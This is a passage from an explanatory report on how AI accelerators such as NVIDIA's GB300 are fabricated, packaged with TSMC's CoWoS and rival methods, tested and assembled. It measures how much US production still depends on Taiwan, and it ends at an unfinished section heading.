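# Making AI accelerators in the United States: chip fabrication, advanced packaging and dependence on Taiwan

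## How an AI accelerator is made and who makes it

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. NVIDIA, the Californian company that leads the market, calls its accelerators GPUs (graphics processing units, after their first use in video games). AMD, Google and Amazon design their own. Data centers buy accelerators as packages rather than bare chips. Each package contains one or more pieces of silicon that carry the processing circuits, several stacks of memory beside them, and a base that wires everything to a circuit board. Companies in several countries contribute, but Taiwan matters most because it makes most of the processor silicon and does most of the work of joining the parts into a package.

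Some fabrication of AI accelerators has begun to move to the United States. *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026) reports that some of the first processors for NVIDIA's GB300 systems came off a production line in Arizona in July 2026. The line belongs to TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), the largest maker of chips for other companies. The silicon was then flown to Taiwan for packaging.

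### From design to server

A GB300 processor, for example, starts as a digital circuit layout that NVIDIA's engineers create with specialized design software, most of it American. They send the finished layout to a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others. In its annual report for fiscal year 2026, NVIDIA says it relies on suppliers for every phase of manufacturing, which spares it the cost and risk of owning plants.

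Under that arrangement, a designer cannot easily change foundries. The customer has to learn the foundry's process, run test chips on it, and wait while the foundry prepares capacity and raises output. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, put the whole cycle at about five years.

The next step takes place in a fab, a factory that makes circuits on silicon wafers, which are polished discs 30 centimeters across. Machines lay down a thin film, project a pattern onto it with light, etch away the parts the pattern leaves exposed, and repeat this layer after layer until each patch of the wafer carries billions of tiny switches (transistors) and the wiring between them. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the finest layers. Three American firms, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, make much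 of the other equipment. *Mapping the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counts more than 500 stages in making a chip, over four to six months.

A finished wafer holds around sixty copies of a processor this large, and some of them do not work. A test machine first presses fine needles onto the contacts of each copy, runs signals through it and records the result. A saw or laser then cuts the wafer into separate rectangles, called dies. This early test matters more for an accelerator than for most chips because a bad die that slips through will ruin the good dies and expensive memory that share its package. NVIDIA's processor needs two good dies, since printing machines cannot expose an area much over eight square centimeters at once.

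The memory is made in different factories. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is a stack of thinned memory dies with vertical wires running through the silicon. It sits within millimeters of the processor and exchanges data with it far faster than memory elsewhere on the board could. NVIDIA buys its memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and in August 2026 it announced a multiyear partnership with SK Hynix on the next generation.

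Advanced packaging joins several dies and memory stacks so densely that they work almost as one chip. *US Microelectronics Packaging Ecosystem* (2023) describes how this lets a designer combine components that different teams designed and made separately, each in the manufacturing process that suits it best. TSMC's main version for accelerators is CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), which mounts the dies on an interposer and the interposer on a substrate. The interposer is a thin layer of very fine wiring that connects the dies to each other and to the memory. The substrate is a board with coarser wiring underneath, which spreads those connections out to a spacing an ordinary circuit board can handle.

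Packaging is slightly unusual work for a foundry. Traditionally, outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies (OSATs) package and test chips for other firms. CSIS's *CHIPS+ and Semiconductor Packaging* contrasts them with integrated device manufacturers, such as Intel, which make chips and package them in-house. TSMC fits neither description because it makes other companies' chips and, for accelerators, packages many of them too.

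The completed package goes through a longer round of tests under power and heat, and it can be sold only after it passes. Contract manufacturers then mount the packages on boards and install the boards in racks. In the Blackwell generation, to which the GB300 belongs, one rack-scale system connects 72 GPUs with 36 general-purpose processors.

| Step | Kind of company | Leading firms | Where most of the work happens |
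|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Chip designer | NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Amazon | United States |
| Wafer fabrication | Foundry | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel behind it | Taiwan |
| Wafer test and dicing | Foundry, OSAT or test specialist | TSMC, ASE, KYEC | Taiwan |
| HBM | Memory maker | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, with Micron's plants in Taiwan and Japan |
| Substrate | Substrate maker | Ibiden, Unimicron | Japan, Taiwan |
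| Advanced packaging | Foundry or OSAT | TSMC, ASE and its subsidiary SPIL, Amkor | Taiwan |
| Final test | OSAT or test specialist | KYEC, ASE | Taiwan |
| Server assembly | Contract manufacturer | Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron | Taiwan, Mexico, United States |

Summaries of the industry tend to combine the later stages of production. *The Global Semiconductor Supply Chain*, from Business Executives for National Security (BENS), divides the chain into research, design, fabrication, and a single last phase for assembly, test and packaging. That is reasonable for a simple chip, but for an accelerator the last phase involves several plants and several industries. A country could build excellent fabs and still have none of those plants or industries.

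### What "3 nm" and "A14" mean

Foundries name each generation of their manufacturing process after a length, such as 3 nm (or N3), 2 nm (N2) and A14. A nanometer (nm) is a billionth of a meter. The A stands for angstrom, a tenth of a nanometer, so A14 means 14 angstroms, or 1.4 nm. Decades ago the number roughly matched a length on the transistor, but today no part of the chip has that size.

The names of TSMC's processes overstate how much its transistors shrink. If lengths really shrank from 2 nm in N2 to 1.4 nm in A14, a transistor would take up (1.4 ÷ 2)², or about half, of its old area, and density would double. TSMC puts the density gain at close to 20 percent. A13, the next variant, prints the A14 design at 97 percent of its length and width. That saves about 6 percent of the area, compared with the 14 percent that shrinking lengths from 1.4 nm to 1.3 nm would save.

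Within one company's range, a smaller number in the process name means a newer process, which is usually faster and more efficient. The numbers are not comparable between companies, because an Intel process and a TSMC process with similar numbers may differ considerably in density. An accelerator also does not need the newest process. *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026), from the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, describes AI processors moving from 4 nm to 3 nm between late 2025 and 2026, while TSMC was already making 2 nm chips in volume.

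### Why US rules reach chips made in Taiwan

An export control is a legal limit on sending a product, software or technical knowledge to certain countries, companies or uses. Exporters usually have to get a license first, which the government can refuse. In the United States, most such controls come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency that writes the list of controlled items, rules on license applications and pursues violators. Under the foreign direct product rule, US export law can also cover an item made abroad if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Leading-edge fabs everywhere, including TSMC's in Taiwan, depend on American tools, so a chip that never enters the United States may still need a US license, depending on how powerful it is and where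 it is going. In August 2022 the government began requiring licenses for NVIDIA's A100 and H100 processors bound for China, and in April 2025 it added the H20, which NVIDIA had designed for Chinese customers under the earlier limits. NVIDIA took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. Deloitte notes that the United States does not produce the most advanced lithography machines and influences who may buy them by coordinating restrictions with allies such as the Netherlands.

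### How packaging went offshore and then ran short

Semiconductor Engineering's *Expanding Advanced Packaging Production in the U.S* describes early chip packaging as simple, manual work that many North American chipmakers did domestically. Starting in the 1970s, they moved it to Asia, where labor was cheaper. Contract packaging companies, called OSATs, emerged there, and many multinational chipmakers then began to give up their own packaging operations.

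Wages were only part of the reason chip packaging concentrated in Asia. CSIS's *Advanced Packaging and the Future of Moore’s Law* adds that Asian packaging plants were near the electronics factories where most chips were headed. Amkor, for example, has its headquarters in the United States but nearly all of its advanced packaging capacity in Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Assessment of the Status of the Microelectronics Industrial Base* (2023) put the US share of the world's assembly, test and packaging below 2 percent and argued that automation could close the cost gap. Automation might do that, but it would not bring US plants closer to customers and suppliers, and in early 2026 NVIDIA still described its supply chain as concentrated mainly in Asia.

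*Behind CoWoS (part 1)* (Ho, 2026) recounts an interview with Shin-Puu Jeng, a former TSMC packaging executive, about how the CoWoS packaging method began. TSMC developed it with Xilinx, an American maker of programmable chips. At one point, trouble with the thin interposers cut the yield to zero, meaning that not one unit worked. They solved the problem, but CoWoS remained an expensive specialty for about a decade. By 2022, *Re-Shoring Advanced Semiconductor Packaging*, a report from Georgetown University's research center CSET, was arguing that packaging should no longer be seen as low-value "back-end" work. As it became harder to improve chips by shrinking transistors, more of the gain in performance had to come from how companies joined the dies. CSET urged the US government to favor fab proposals that included a packaging plant on the same site.

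Demand for AI accelerators then surged in 2023, when packaging plants were still sized for a specialty product. According to TrendForce, CoWoS has been in short supply ever since, even though TSMC has kept expanding capacity. Part of the reason is that each new accelerator tends to be larger than the last and to take up more packaging capacity, so demand for capacity grows faster than the number of chips. The shortage also spread to packaging equipment, substrates and other materials. NVIDIA saw this early and reserved wafers, CoWoS capacity, memory, substrates and even the special glass cloth used in substrates. An accelerator cannot ship if any one of these inputs is missing, even if its processor dies are ready. Google was slower to secure some components, and the resulting shortages held back its products.

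The most convincing evidence of the packaging shortage comes from TSMC. In July 2026 an analyst asked Wei about Intel's rival packaging method, EMIB-T. Wei answered that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth, and that he hoped the rival would succeed. Intel's success could help TSMC, which earns most of its money from wafers, because customers who cannot get their dies packaged have less reason to order more. Packaging used to be the cheap end of the business, but TSMC's 2026 capital budget of $60 billion to $64 billion gives 10 to 20 percent to a category that combines packaging, testing, mask making and other items.

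By September, TSMC's most advanced wafers had become scarce as well as its packaging capacity, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). TrendForce forecast in April that the packaging shortage would start to ease slightly by 2027, as TSMC expands its CoWoS capacity by more than 60 percent and orders spill over to SPIL, Amkor and Intel. That forecast may prove optimistic, because Wei said in October that the overall gap between supply and demand was still large and that customers were raising their requests faster than he could predict the outcome (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

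Advanced packaging capacity is scarce and concentrated in Taiwan, so a new fab in Arizona adds dies to the queue for packaging in Taiwan. *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (James, 2026) reported in July 2026 that crucial packaging steps for NVIDIA's Blackwell processors were still done offshore, even as the companies celebrated an American supply chain. A month earlier, TSMC had signed a ten-year agreement to buy packaging and testing from Amkor, which is building a plant near TSMC's fabs in Peoria, Arizona. *TSMC, Amkor Form Packaging/Test Partnership* (LaPedus) gives early 2028 as the expected start of production there. Amkor's chief executive, Kevin Engel, described the goal as a "full U.S. supply chain from advanced silicon manufacturing to tested packaged devices." This requires making the wafer, testing and dicing it, joining the dies to memory on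 an interposer and substrate, and testing the finished package, all in the United States. The memory and substrates could still come from Asia, so the accelerator would not be wholly American.

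## How advanced packaging and testing work

A complete American supply chain would need packaging lines that do two kinds of work. Some of it resembles chipmaking, and the rest is assembly to within a few thousandths of a millimeter, followed by long tests. CoWoS involves both. *Methodology*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, assumes that a processor spends one to four weeks in wafer test and dicing, then about eight more in packaging, final assembly and testing.

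### CoWoS step by step

The original version, CoWoS-S, connects the dies through an interposer cut from a silicon wafer. *AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) describes how a plant makes one. The plant etches deep, narrow holes into a blank wafer, lines them with an insulator and a metal barrier, and fills them with copper. The filled holes are through-silicon vias (TSVs), vertical wires that will carry power and signals between the dies above and the substrate below. They stop partway through the wafer, which is still at full thickness. The plant then builds layers of horizontal wiring on the top surface by printing, etching, plating and polishing, as a fab does, and finishes with tiny copper pillars capped with solder.

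The interposer has no transistors, so it is much simpler than a processor, but making it requires the same sort of machines and equally clean air. In 2023, packaging companies such as ASE and Amkor had to buy their silicon interposers from a foundry such as Taiwan's UMC. A new packaging plant may therefore depend on a wafer plant somewhere else, even when the processor dies are made nearby. The usual faults in an interposer are a gap in the copper or a speck of dust that breaks a wire. The plant can test the interposer before any die goes onto it, according to a university course on chip assembly (CIHLab, 2025).

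Next, a machine called a flip-chip bonder places each processor die and each HBM stack face down on the interposer, which is still part of its wafer. The wafer passes through an oven, where the solder melts and forms joints called microbumps. The plant then washes away the flux, a chemical that helps solder stick to metal. *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package*, a TSMC paper by Hu, Liang and colleagues, gives the spacing of the microbumps as 30 to 60 microns (thousandths of a millimeter), roughly the width of a human hair. A die that lands slightly off its pads can leave one joint open or connect two that should be separate. Heat can also cause bad joints, because processors and memory stacks contain different materials and bend by different amounts in the oven, so a corner may lift before the solder sets.

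The joints are fragile at this point. The plant dispenses liquid epoxy, called underfill, along one edge of each die, and capillary action draws it into the gap. Once it has hardened, the underfill spreads stress across the whole die, so the solder no longer carries it alone. An air bubble leaves some solder bumps unsupported, and they may crack after the chip has warmed and cooled many times. A second resin, the molding compound, fills the spaces around the dies, and a polisher levels the top.

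The plant then flips the molded wafer and grinds the back of the interposer until it is about 100 microns thick and the copper ends of the TSVs show. Silicon this thin bends and cracks easily, so if the molded dies are not stiff enough to support it, the plant attaches a temporary carrier, often of glass. It then adds a second, coarser set of solder bumps on the back and saws the wafer into modules, each with one accelerator's dies and memory.

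The factory attaches each module to its substrate with more solder, another pass through an oven and more underfill. The substrate is mostly organic material, which shrinks more than silicon as the assembly cools. This difference bends the package and strains the joints farthest from its center. *Supercarrier Redistribution Layers to Realize Ultra Large 2.5D Wafer Scale Packaging*, a 2023 paper by Hou, Lee and colleagues, said that TSMC's attachment machines could handle interposers 65 millimeters long, but that this step would become a bottleneck at 75 to 85 millimeters. Too much bending also makes the package harder for the next factory to mount, because it will not sit flat on its circuit board.

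Finally, the plant attaches a metal lid or ring. A lid protects the dies and spreads their heat, but it needs a layer of heat-conducting material underneath, and a gap in that layer creates a hot spot. A ring only stiffens the edge and leaves the silicon bare, so the server's cooler can touch it directly. Hou and colleagues preferred the ring for packages 91 millimeters on a side. It saved the cost of the extra layer, removed a barrier to heat, and still kept the package from bending more than 0.2 millimeters.

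| Step | Main tools | Main materials | Working space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interposer | Printing machines, etchers, deposition and copper-plating tools, polishers | Silicon wafers, light-sensitive coating, copper | Fab-grade clean room |
| Bonding | Flip-chip bonders, ovens, flux washers | Tested dies and HBM, flux, solder | Cleaner than traditional packaging needs, since dust can block a joint |
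| Filling and molding | Dispensers, molding presses, curing ovens | Epoxy resins | Clean room with steady temperature and humidity |
| Thinning, bumping and cutting | Grinders, plating tools, saws | Temporary carriers, copper, solder | Clean room, with the dirty grinding and sawing kept apart |
| Mounting and lid | Attachment machines, ovens, dispensers | Substrates, lids or rings, heat-conducting material | Traditional packaging clean room |
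| Package test | Testers, handling robots, burn-in chambers | Test sockets | Less strict air, but heavy power and cooling |

### Small failure rates multiply

A package such as NVIDIA's B200, with two processor dies and eight HBM stacks, needs ten attachments to the interposer. One bad attachment can ruin the package. Intel's Pooya Tadayon gives the rule for stacked chips, which is to multiply the yields (the shares that work) of all the parts. If every attachment has the same chance of success and failures are independent, then:

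- at 99 percent each, 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904, so about 90 percent of packages are good
- at 99.9 percent each, 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.990, so about 99 percent are good

Larger packages are harder to assemble without defects because more parts must be attached successfully. TSMC plans a package for 2028 with around 10 large processor dies and 20 HBM stacks (TSMC, 2026). If each of these 30 attachments had a 99 percent chance of success, only 74 percent of packages would be good. At 99.9 percent, the share would rise to 97 percent.

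The calculation leaves out failures in mounting on the substrate, for which *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) multiplies in a separate yield. It also assumes that failures are independent, but one badly adjusted bonder can spoil a whole day's output. Designers can offset some failures by including spare connections and routing signals around a broken one. Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Accelerator Testing Depends On DFT Innovations* describes this kind of repair as increasingly important to yield.

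When a finished package fails, everything in it is usually lost, because resin has set around thousands of joints and a plant cannot remove a good memory stack without damaging it. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the memory in each B200 at $2,900 and the processor dies at $900. Each failure therefore wastes about $3,800 of good parts, plus the packaging work. At a packaging yield of Y, a company has to buy $3,800 ÷ Y of parts for each good package. Failures add about $950 to the parts cost of each good package at 80 percent yield, $420 at 90 percent and $80 at 98 percent.

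Epoch AI estimates this loss at about $1,000, with a range of $420 to $1,700. It assumed a yield of 65 to 95 percent, which made sense for Blackwell's early production but now looks too low for TSMC. In May, a TSMC vice president said that yields on the company's largest CoWoS packages were above 98 percent (Chang and Chao, *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium*, 2026). In August, another TSMC executive said that some products had reached 99 percent, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026).

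A new plant should not count on those figures at the start. If its yield begins at 80 percent, it will scrap one set of memory in every five. While HBM is scarce, losing the memory can do more harm than losing the money spent on it, because there may be no replacement stacks to buy.

### What each test finds

The wafer test, done before the wafer is cut, identifies defective processor dies so that they are not packaged. Epoch AI assumes that 40 to 70 percent of B200 dies work, with 60 percent most likely. At 60 percent, if TSMC packaged the dies in pairs without testing them first, both would work in only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent of packages.

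Testers also make mistakes. The cost model in *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* includes this with a simple formula. If Y is the true yield of the dies and T is the accuracy of the test, the share that passes is:

Y × T + (1 − Y) × (1 − T)

The second term accounts for bad dies that pass the wafer test. With a yield of 60 percent and a test that is right 99 percent of the time, 59.8 percent of dies pass, and about 0.7 percent of those are bad. A package with two processor dies has about a 1.3 percent chance of containing a bad one. If the test is right only 95 percent of the time, the chance rises to nearly 7 percent. A slightly worse wafer test could therefore ruin more otherwise good packages than all the bonding steps on a mature line.

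Memory makers face the same problem inside each HBM stack, which may contain more than a dozen dies. Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding* notes that one unrepairable defect ruins the whole stack. Makers therefore test the bottom die, the memory dies before stacking, and the completed stack. Electronic Design's *When AI Meets HBM*, by two employees of Teradyne, which makes test equipment, includes another test after the memory is in the finished package.

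Cutting the wafer puts mechanical stress on the dies and can damage some that have already passed testing. Some plants therefore test dies again after cutting. They use better temperature control for this test because a loose die heats up faster without the rest of the wafer to absorb its heat. Semiconductor Engineering's *Singulated Die Test Ensures Stacked Die Quality As Power Density Rises* argues for this second test. The article comes from work by Advantest, which sells the equipment, and it acknowledges that customers are still deciding which chips justify the cost. The case seems strong for a die that will share a package with $2,900 of memory.

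After assembly, the final test checks that the whole package works and sorts packages by performance. It can find faults that did not exist earlier. Synopsys' *Production Test of System-in-Package with Die-to-Die PHY IP* gives the example of a defective bump, which a test of the separate die may miss.

Burn-in tests for parts that work now but would fail early. The plant runs the chip hotter and at a higher voltage than in normal use, which speeds up aging and makes weak parts fail before they reach a customer. Semiconductor Engineering's *Easing the stress for package level burn in* warns that too much stress can damage good chips. Burn-in traditionally comes after packaging, when a failure also means losing the memory in the package. Intel offers to do some burn-in on separate dies, which would expose weak processors while they are still cheap to throw away.

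A system-level test runs the package with software, power and heat close to those of real use. This can reveal faults that appear only under certain combinations of conditions. The worst of these faults cause what engineers call silent data corruption, in which the chip produces wrong answers without any error message. A chip with such a fault could pass every other test and then corrupt calculations in a data center for months.

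Chipmakers have added these stages over time. *Burn-In at an Inflection Point* (Israni, 2026) lists only a wafer test and a final test for high-performance chips in 2000. System-level testing was in use by 2015, and burn-in of production chips came later.

Long tests need a lot of equipment. Electronic Design's *System-Level Test for Next-Generation AI and HPC Devices* says that test sequences for AI accelerators and similar chips can last from 30 minutes to more than two hours. At two hours per test, one socket handles 12 packages a day, or 4,380 a year. A plant that makes a million accelerators a year would need about 230 sockets running continuously, and more to allow for repairs. In Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Accelerators Usher In New Era For IC Test*, an Amkor engineer puts the power of AI packages at 300 to 2,000 watts each. At 2,000 watts, 230 packages under test would draw nearly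 half a megawatt, all of which the plant would have to remove as heat.

### How many packages fit on a wafer

CoWoS interposers are made on round wafers, where large rectangles fit badly. Engineers measure interposers in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a printing machine can expose at once, about 858 square millimeters (TSMC's papers use 830). TSMC's *CoWoS* page gives 3.3 reticles as the limit for a solid silicon interposer.

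A 300-millimeter wafer has an area of π × 150², or about 70,700 square millimeters. That is about 25 times the area of an interposer of 3.3 reticles, which covers about 2,830 square millimeters at 858 per reticle.

The real number is much lower. If each interposer measures 47 by 60 millimeters and the plant cannot use the outer 3 millimeters of the wafer, the margin that Epoch AI allows, a regular grid fits 16 interposers in rows of 2, 4, 4, 4 and 2. They cover only 64 percent of the wafer, and the rest is scrap around the curved edge. At a yield of 98 percent, the wafer gives between 15 and 16 good packages on average.

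The waste grows with the size of the interposer. NVIDIA's Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, needs an interposer of about 5.5 reticles. By area, 15 of these would fit on a wafer, but TrendForce's *TSMC Advances Panel-Level Packaging, CoPoS Pilot Line Reportedly Set for June Completion* (2026) gives the actual number as 7, or in some cases as few as 4. An interposer of 14 reticles would be about 110 millimeters square, and only two or three would fit on a wafer. A plant's capacity in wafers per month is therefore a poor guide to how many accelerators it can make unless the package size is also known.

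### Bridges in place of a large interposer

Size causes a second problem because an interposer larger than one reticle needs several exposures side by side, and the wires have to meet exactly at the seams. Hu and colleagues made one three reticles in size with four exposures, but found that going further would slow production and make the seams hard to control.

A bigger piece of silicon is also more likely to contain a defect. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022) uses a standard formula for this:

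yield = (1 + DS/c)⁻ᶜ

D is the number of defects per unit of area, S is the area, and c describes how much the defects cluster. As an illustration, with 0.02 defects per square centimeter and c = 10, a solid interposer of 25 square centimeters would yield about 61 percent. A piece of 1 square centimeter would yield 98 percent, and the plant could discard bad pieces before using them.

CoWoS-L, the version used in Blackwell, applies this idea. The plant sets small silicon bridges into a sheet of molding compound, with copper posts between them to carry power vertically, and adds a layer of wiring on each side. Only the bridges have the finest wires, as narrow as 0.8 microns, and they sit where two dies exchange a lot of data. The molding compound also absorbs some of the stress between silicon and substrate. However, the process is longer and has more parts to place. Early Blackwell production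 had low yields until a change to one of the printing masks fixed the problem in late 2024, according to Epoch AI. The finished sheet is as large as a solid interposer, so no more of them fit on a wafer.

CoWoS-R uses only copper wiring in layers of polymer, without the bridges. It is more flexible and tolerates heat better, but its wires are at least 2 microns wide, so it cannot connect dies as densely. TSMC recommends CoWoS-L or CoWoS-R for anything above 3.3 reticles.

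Intel's EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge) needs no interposer. Intel's *Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge (EMIB) revolutionizes chip packaging interconnect technology* (2025) explains that the substrate maker glues small silicon bridges into cavities in the substrate and builds more wiring over them. The dies attach directly to the substrate, and their bumps need to be closely spaced only above a bridge. Intel has made EMIB products in volume since 2017. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical wires through the bridge to deliver power to HBM.

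The best argument for EMIB is that it wastes less wafer area. Its bridges are small enough to fill a round wafer well, and its substrates are cut from rectangular panels. In *Intel Foundry's Advanced Packaging Innovations Lead the Industry*, Gardner claims that EMIB-T uses about 90 percent of its wafers, compared with as little as 60 percent for interposers in packages above eight reticles. Gardner runs Intel's packaging business, but the comparison is believable, since even the much smaller interposer in the calculation above used only 64 percent. However, EMIB makes the substrate harder to produce, and TSMC's head of packaging expects substrates to stay in short supply for years.

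Intel's argument about yield is weaker. Futurum Group's *Packaging the AI Frontier* (2026), which relies partly on Intel's data, says that better packaging yield could cut the cost of an accelerator by up to 21.6 percent, but that figure assumes that the rival process ruins many packages. In May 2026, Chang and Chao cited a reported yield of about 90 percent for EMIB-T, compared with 98 percent for TSMC. At the B200's costs, EMIB-T would waste about $340 more in parts for each good package. Intel may well close the gap, and a customer who cannot get any CoWoS capacity might accept the loss anyway, since the accelerator sells for more than $30,000.

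### Stacking, fan-out and panels

All of these methods put dies side by side, but engineers can also stack one die directly on top of another. TSMC calls its stacking method SoIC (system on integrated chips), and Intel calls its equivalent Foveros Direct. Intel also uses the name Foveros for some interposer packages, so buyers cannot tell from that name alone which method a package uses.

SoIC and Foveros Direct both use hybrid bonding, which joins the copper contacts of two dies without solder, so the contacts can be much closer together. SoIC reached a spacing of 6 microns in 2025, and Futurum Group gives 9 microns for Foveros Direct. Reducing the spacing from 45 microns, in the middle of the range for CoWoS microbumps, to 6 microns fits about 56 times as many connections into the same area ((45 ÷ 6)² ≈ 56). TrendForce reports the same 56-fold gain over the CoWoS of 2015, along with five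 times better energy efficiency.

Hybrid bonding is difficult, however. The surfaces have to be extremely flat and clean, because a particle between them can hold the dies apart. Heat from the lower die has to escape through the upper one. In Semiconductor Engineering's article on HBM4, a manager at UMC says that memory makers can test layers before soldering them, but that hybrid bonding would make the sequence of tests very difficult. Memory makers have kept microbumps for HBM4 for now. A stacked processor still needs an interposer or bridges to connect to the HBM beside it. AMD is a major customer for SoIC.

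Fan-out packaging is simpler. In TSMC's version, InFO (integrated fan-out), the plant molds the die into an artificial wafer and builds wiring that spreads outward past the die's edges. Semiconductor Digest's *Insights From Leading Edge* (2016) describes a reported process in which the plant plates copper pillars onto the die, places it face up on tape, molds resin around it, polishes until the pillars show, and adds the wiring. The package has no silicon interposer, so it is thin and relatively cheap. Apple uses InFO for phone processors.

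InFO suits accelerators less well because the plant places the die in the package before building the wiring. If the wiring fails, the die is lost, which is easier to accept for a cheaper phone chip. With CoWoS, the plant can finish and test the interposer before attaching a processor and eight stacks of memory to it.

Panel packaging is meant to reduce the area wasted at the edge of a round wafer. TSMC calls its version CoPoS (chip on panel on substrate). The first panels are 310 millimeters square, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says panel packaging won't replace CoWoS anytime soon* (2026). With the same 3-millimeter margin, such a panel holds 30 of the 47-by-60-millimeter interposers, compared with 16 on a wafer, although it has only 36 percent more area. The gain is smaller for 14-reticle interposers, because only four fit on the panel. A later panel size, 515 by 510 millimeters,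 would hold 16 of these.

But panel tools are much less advanced than the machines CoWoS uses to handle round silicon wafers, which have had decades of investment. Kevin Zhang, a TSMC executive, told Tom's Hardware that panel processes cannot yet produce features as fine as wafer-level processes can, and presented CoPoS as an additional option. Large panels also warp more, and glass ones can develop tiny cracks, which TrendForce's *Advanced Packaging* (2026) counts among the main obstacles. SemiVision's *The Next AI Packaging Bottleneck* (2026) says some investors oversimplify CoPoS by assuming it just means replacing silicon interposers with glass.

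Chen reported in June that a TSMC subsidiary had installed the first demonstration tools (*Global suppliers race accelerates*, 2026). TrendForce forecasts trial production in 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028 (CNA, *台積電布局CoPoS 集邦：設備材料商進入驗證關鍵期*, 2026). Tom's Hardware considers 2029 or 2030 more likely for the first products because nobody knows yet how the new tools will behave. The later dates seem safer for planning because CoWoS itself caught on slowly. Anyone who builds a plant before then has to choose a wafer-based method or EMIB, and perhaps leave space for panels.

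### Moving a package to another company's line

A package design is tied to a particular manufacturing process. The spacing of the bumps is built into the processor's top layers, so a die designed for one packaging method may not fit another. EMIB, for example, works best with two different spacings on the same die, whereas a CoWoS interposer can accept fine bumps everywhere. The wiring between dies follows one manufacturer's rules for width, spacing and electrical behavior. Engineers also tune the resins, substrate and oven temperatures together to limit how much the package bends, so changing one material can make it bend too much. TSMC has found that even on its own lines, parts from additional suppliers make the process harder to control because they expand and conduct heat slightly differently.

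Intel says that EMIB-T makes conversion easier. The vertical wires in its bridges can deliver power from below, more like the TSVs in an interposer, and Gardner writes that customers can move designs "without major modifications." This is plausible for the processor's circuits, but the customer still needs a new substrate, new simulations of heat and stress, new test hardware, and another round of qualification.

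Qualification means showing that a line can make a package reliably, and some of the tests can't be shortened. For their CoWoS-L design, Hu and colleagues put packages through 1,500 temperature cycles between −40 and 125 degrees Celsius, 264 hours in hot, humid air, and 1,500 hours of storage at 150 degrees. They measured electrical resistance before and after and found no significant change. The storage test alone takes 62 days, but a plant can run the others at the same time, so passing on the first attempt takes a little over two months. After a failure, engineers have to find the cause, change the process and start again.

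The stress tests come near the end of a package's development. According to TrendForce's August report, TSMC plans to publish the conditions for a new package six quarters before mass production, so that suppliers can respond, and to decide one year before mass production what it will validate. Working in parallel with suppliers has cut the time between CoWoS generations from about two years to one. TSMC does this with experienced staff and working lines. A company copying an existing package on a new line has less to develop than TSMC, but its staff have more to learn. For such a company, 12 to 18 months from working tools to volume production seems reasonable. That is far shorter than the roughly five years Wei gave for moving a processor to another foundry.

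Using the same packaging technique in Taiwan and the United States avoids much of the redesign. TSMC and Amkor are doing this in Arizona, where Amkor is to package chips with methods that TSMC has approved. AnySilicon's *TSMC and Amkor Technology Sign 10-Year U.S. Advanced Packaging Agreement* (2026) notes that the companies must still qualify their processes, install specialized equipment, develop local suppliers and find engineers who know the work. Customers will also want to test packages from the new plant before they commit scarce memory to it, even if the same design has been made in Taiwan for years.

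## Measuring how far the United States depends on Taiwan

As of early December 2026, no packaging line in the United States makes NVIDIA's AI accelerators. America's AI supply chain "now starts and ends in the U.S.," as James put it in July. TSMC makes some of the processor dies in Phoenix and contract manufacturers build servers in Texas, but the packaging in between happens in Taiwan.

### How to test a "made in America" claim

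In the August 2026 update to its running account of its American manufacturing, NVIDIA says that the Phoenix fab makes Blackwell wafers in volume and that a new Wistron plant in Fort Worth already produces the GB300 "superchip," a board that carries finished packages. Both claims are probably true. But the dies on a wafer must be packaged before they become accelerators, and NVIDIA does not explain how the dies made in Phoenix get into the packages on the Fort Worth boards.

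The simplest test is to list the production steps and write a place next to each one. For a GB300 with dies from Arizona, the list looks like this:

| Step | Place |
|---|---|
| Wafer fabrication | Phoenix |
| HBM | Mostly South Korea |
| Substrate | Japan or Taiwan |
| CoWoS packaging | Taiwan |
| Final package test | Taiwan |
| Boards and servers | Texas, for some of them |

A claim about US production may also hold for only some products. I-Connect007, an electronics trade publication, points out that NVIDIA's RTX Pro 6000 workstation processor and most of its gaming cards do not need CoWoS, so companies could make them entirely in the United States. An announcement of an all-American NVIDIA chip may refer to one of those.

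Dependence on Taiwan also varies by chip generation. TSMC's only Arizona fab in production runs N4, a 4 nm-class process that suits Blackwell, but Rubin uses a 3 nm process. TSMC does not expect volume production of 3 nm chips in Arizona until the second half of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Until then, all of Rubin's processor dies must come from Taiwan.

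### From Phoenix to Taiwan and back

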